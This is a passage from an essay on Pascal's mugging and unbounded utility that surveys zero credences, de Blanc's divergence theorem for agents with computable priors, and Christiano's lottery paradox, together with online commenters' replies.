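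That way out fails if the victim names the amount himself. Another commenter imagines "Pascal's Reformed Mugger", who offers any amount of utility the victim asks for, one time only, and wants nothing in return. Because the victim chooses the amount, it is not evidence about the mugger. If his credence that the mugger would grant any request is 10⁻¹⁶, a request for N utils is worth at least 10⁻¹⁶ × N. No request is best, because some larger request is always worth more. If the mugger charges a wallet, the victim should hand it over and ask for more than 10¹⁶ utils. He can avoid this only if that credence is exactly zero.

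### What a zero costs

Hiller and Hasan's mugger complained that nobody should give zero credence to something possible. The main reason is that no evidence can raise a credence of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A very small positive credence can also stay small despite strong evidence, but enough evidence will make it large.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* recommends giving zero credence to infinite payoffs. A commenter illustrates the problem with this using two examples. In the first, you wake up in what appears to be the heaven of the Bible, with many of the details about right, and millennia pass. If you started with zero credence that heaven would last forever, you still have zero credence in it now. In the second, people colonise space, travel far beyond today's observable universe,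 and discover that all the evidence for an end to the universe was mistaken. They too would have to remain certain that it will end.

The post's author replies that after waking up in heaven he would sooner believe he had gone insane. The commenter gives this some weight, but points out that the colonists have no such reason to doubt their senses.

A better reply uses the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of credence, in which a person's probabilities describe his choices: he gives A a higher probability than B if he would rather have a prize depend on A. So he can give a claim probability zero without finding it inconceivable. If someone picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random, with no part of the range favoured, every particular number has probability zero, yet one of them is picked. The author accepts the implication that he would rather have a prize depend on a fair coin landing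 heads 1,000 times in a row than on the mugger telling the truth.

This makes the zero credence coherent but not reasonable. The commenter compares it to insisting, for no particular reason, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and barely changing your mind as a million flips come out half heads and half tails. The author replies that all learning rests on some assumption of this kind. Someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely would learn nothing from seeing 99 heads, and would still give the next toss an even chance of heads. We learn only because we assume from the start that simple patterns are more likely, and the author thinks we adopt that assumption because we couldn't manage without it. But a preference for simple patterns lets us learn from the tosses, whereas a zero credence prevents us from ever learning that the mugger has unlimited power.

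### Power with an unknown limit

The victim can believe that the mugger's power is enormous without giving any credence to the idea that it is unlimited. Bostrom's mugger says he can deliver any finite amount he chooses, and later that his powers are "strictly finite". The first statement rules out a largest payoff, even though every payoff is finite. The second might mean that there is a largest payoff, L, which the victim doesn't know.

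If L exists and is a whole number, exactly one of the possibilities L = 0, L = 1, L = 2 and so on is true. *Countable additivity* is the rule that the credence that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Here the sum is 1. The credence that L is at least N is what remains of that sum after the first N terms, so it must go to zero as N grows. If the size of the promise isn't evidence about L, p(N) can't be higher than this, so it goes to zero too. Without countable additivity, a person could be certain that L is finite, give each value of L a credence of zero, and still be certain that L is larger than any number the mugger might name.

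If a victim accepts countable additivity and is sure that there is some limit L on what the mugger can deliver, his credence that the mugger can deliver a given amount must approach zero as the amount grows. This credence can fall at any rate, because any sequence that starts at 1 and decreases to zero, however slowly, matches some spread of credence over L. No offer could be worth more than L to him if he knew L, but if he spreads his credence over infinitely many possible limits, there may be no upper bound on what an offer could be worth to him.

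Ordinary learning from experience leads to just such a spread. Imagine that the mugger demonstrates his magic by producing 1 util, then 2, then 4, doubling each time. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who knows nothing else gives the first doubling a credence of ½, the second ⅔ if the first succeeds, the third ¾, and so on. In advance, his credence that k doublings will all succeed is

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × ... × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1).

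This goes to zero, so he is certain that the doubling will stop somewhere. But k doublings multiply the payoff by 2ᵏ while his credence falls only to 1/(k + 1). Even if his credence that the mugger can produce the first util is 10⁻¹⁶, and he thinks that a mugger who can do this would keep whatever promises he could, a promise of 2⁶⁰ utils (about 10¹⁸) is worth

2⁶⁰ × 10⁻¹⁶/61 = 1.9 utils.

If a victim's credence that L is at least N is a/N, he gives each further doubling a credence of ½, even after a hundred doublings have succeeded. That is odd when the magician has never failed, and being certain that his power has a limit doesn't justify it.

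### De Blanc's theorem

The mugger's promise is only one way a victim might receive an enormous payoff. De Blanc considers someone who gives some credence to every possibility that a computer program could describe, and shows that no computable schedule of falling credences is fast enough to keep that person's expected value bounded.

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the world is an unknown function. A person feeds it a whole number and gets a whole number back, and he has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem makes two assumptions:

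1. He gives positive credence to every function that a program can compute for all inputs and that fits the results so far. If we number all the programs, there is also a computable rule that takes a program's number and gives a positive lower bound on his credence in the function it computes. The credences themselves need not be computable.
2. His utility depends on the output and is unbounded. Its size is always at least that of some unbounded function that a program can compute.

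If a computable utility function is unbounded, the sum of utility times credence over all hypotheses does not converge for any untried input, and de Blanc calls the expected utility undefined. A bounded utility function always gives a finite total, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

The proof uses a function B, where B(x) is the largest number that any of the first x programs returns when run on the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. For every computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x.

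De Blanc then turns each program that finishes into a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis agrees with every past result, but on the new input it returns an outcome whose utility is at least the program's output. This construction is mechanical, so a computer can calculate a lower bound on the credence in each such hypothesis from the original program's number. One divided by that bound is also computable, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, some hypothesis has a utility of at least 1 divided by its credence, and so adds a term of at least 1 in absolute value to the expected value. The series can't converge because it has infinitely many such terms.

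The victim can escape by rejecting the first assumption, that his credences have a positive computable lower bound. No such bound exists if he makes his credence in every hypothesis inversely proportional to its payoff. But he has to know what a program will return to apply this penalty to it, and there is no general method for determining in advance whether a program will return anything. So his credences would have to depend on something he can't always calculate, or he would have to give some describable worlds zero credence.

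A preference for short descriptions doesn't help, because it satisfies the assumption. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, gives the example of halving the credence with each successive program on a list. He extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly: if utility depends on observations and is unbounded above in a way that a program can detect, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. A commenter on LessWrong suggests a simpler route to the 2007 result. A short program can pick a utility at random with the odds of the St Petersburg game and then search for an outcome worth at least that much, so a prior that favours short programs can't give this game a negligible credence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, lets an agent that acts and observes repeatedly pursue general utility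 functions, but requires them to be continuous for an optimal policy to exist. Roughly, continuity means that a long enough stretch of history determines the utility to any desired accuracy. If only finitely many things can happen at each step, continuity also makes utility bounded.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. Utility could depend on something other than the agent's own perceptions. De Blanc assumed that it doesn't, which he admits is like supposing that a person cares about his perception of his family and not about his family. Utility could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence of observations were the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility would be unbounded, but every policy would still have a finite expected utility. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. Or its utility could be bounded, which de Blanc thinks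 may be the simplest choice.

The LessWrong post *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* tries to refute the 2007 theorem by choosing a convenient set of possible worlds, and maintains that the theorem should hold for any consistent choice. But the theorem doesn't allow this choice, because the set must include every computable function that fits the data. The example therefore shows that someone who considers fewer hypotheses may avoid the problem, which de Blanc accepts. However, like the believer in a finite heaven, that person can't be led by any evidence to reconsider a world they have excluded.

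### A lottery that is better than itself

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, another LessWrong post, finds a contradiction without assuming that the person calculates expected utility. It assumes only that he ranks *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and that for every prize there is another more than twice as good.

A lottery has prizes of 1, 3, 9, 27 utils and so on, each three times the last. It gives a ½ chance of nothing, a ¼ chance of 1 util, a ⅛ chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on. Someone offers to exchange whatever you win for an even chance of the next prize up, with nothing if you lose. If you won nothing, you get an even chance of 1 util. Every exchange is an improvement, since an even chance of 3 utils is better than 1 util for certain. Replacing every possible result of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery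 better, by a principle that Christiano calls Dominance.

But the exchange produces the same lottery, which is therefore better than itself. The chance of winning nothing is half the total probability, or ½. The chance of winning 1 util is half the old chance of winning nothing, or ¼. The chance of winning 3 utils is half the old chance of winning 1, or ⅛, and so on up the list.

Alternating gains and losses create a further problem, because the same lottery can seem both bad and good. Suppose a lottery gives a ½ chance of gaining 1 util, a ¼ chance of losing 3, a ⅛ chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If each gain is paired with the loss after it, the first pair contributes ½ − ¾ = −¼ and every later pair is also unfavourable, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If the first gain is set aside and each loss is paired with the gain after it, the first pair contributes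 −¾ + 9/8 = 3/8. Every later pair is also favourable, as is the first gain, so the lottery seems better than nothing. To avoid the contradiction, a person must give up the principle that a mixture of bad lotteries can't be good, and Christiano finds it hard to think of a more fundamental one.

He regards bounded utility as by far the easiest way out. He thinks anyone who insists on unbounded utility should consider giving up probabilities as a way of representing uncertainty. The post notes that its argument closely resembles Beckstead and Thomas's in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They show that every theory of gambles is "reckless", "timid" or "non-transitive". A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in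 risk. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Some defenders of fanaticism attribute such puzzles to the strangeness of infinity. *Why I'm a fanatic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames "weird math" for a gamble whose every possible result is a disappointment, so that the player always wants to trade the result away. A commenter answers that the usual arguments for the principles behind fanaticism apply just as well to infinite lotteries, where they imply that utility is bounded. Making an exception for infinite lotteries therefore weakens the case for fanaticism.

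Falling credences don't refute the results of Christiano or of Beckstead and Thomas, which are about how to rank gambles whose probabilities are given. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* therefore calls its penalty a loophole. The penalty may keep a person from facing one of these gambles in practice, but it wouldn't help him if God told him the odds.

### Can we restrict which credences are allowed?

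The first commenter on Christiano's post proposes ruling out these gambles. They see nothing wrong with unbounded utility as long as extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough for expected utility to be finite. We could allow only credences that meet this condition. Most of what we do with credences would preserve it. A mixture of two gambles with finite expected utility also has finite expected utility, and learning that something with credence q is true can multiply the expected size of the payoff by at most 1/q.

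But mixing *infinitely* many allowed gambles can lead outside the allowed set. A guaranteed prize of 2ᵏ utils has a finite value for every k, but a mixture that gives each prize a credence of 2⁻ᵏ is the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite. A second commenter considers this the weak point of Christiano's proof, which assumes that a person has preferences over every possible lottery, including infinite mixtures. The commenter suggests that something like Hanson's leverage penalty might keep our credences within the allowed set.

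Christiano has two objections. First, his own credences don't fall fast enough to keep expected value bounded. When he considers how many happy people there might be, the expected number diverges, as in the St Petersburg game. A universe with 3↑↑↑3 people seems to him only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours, and he has never heard anyone seriously argue that we should be perfectly confident that the world isn't that large. Second, he argues that a leverage penalty applies to the wrong thing. It makes one person unlikely to decide the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others. But if that is possible at all, so is a universe in which 3↑↑↑3 people make similar everyday choices, and the stakes there are just as large.

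The second commenter agrees that the argument from our actual credences addresses the central question, but he isn't persuaded by it. He is comfortable using probabilities once he has divided a situation into a few actions and outcomes, such as coming home with or without milk, but he doubts that whole universes are outcomes of the same kind. A stricter version of this idea would allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano answers this restriction in a footnote. Even if each of the infinitely many decisions a person might face has only finitely many outcomes, his parents' choices influence how he would act in all of them, so his parents already face an infinite lottery.

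If Christiano describes his credences correctly, the restriction would require him to change them to keep the total finite, and he would need evidence that justifies the change. The restriction also does little to stop a victim from handing over his wallet. Suppose the victim thinks that the chance of a mugger promising N utils is proportional to 1/N³, and has a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the mugger will keep any given promise. The average promise is then about 1.4 utils, so before the mugger speaks, paying him is worth about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ utils. This value stays finite whatever promise the victim hears. But if the mugger promises 10¹⁸ utils, the offer is worth 100 utils, and the victim hands over his wallet. The original Anti-Mugging Axiom failed in the same way.
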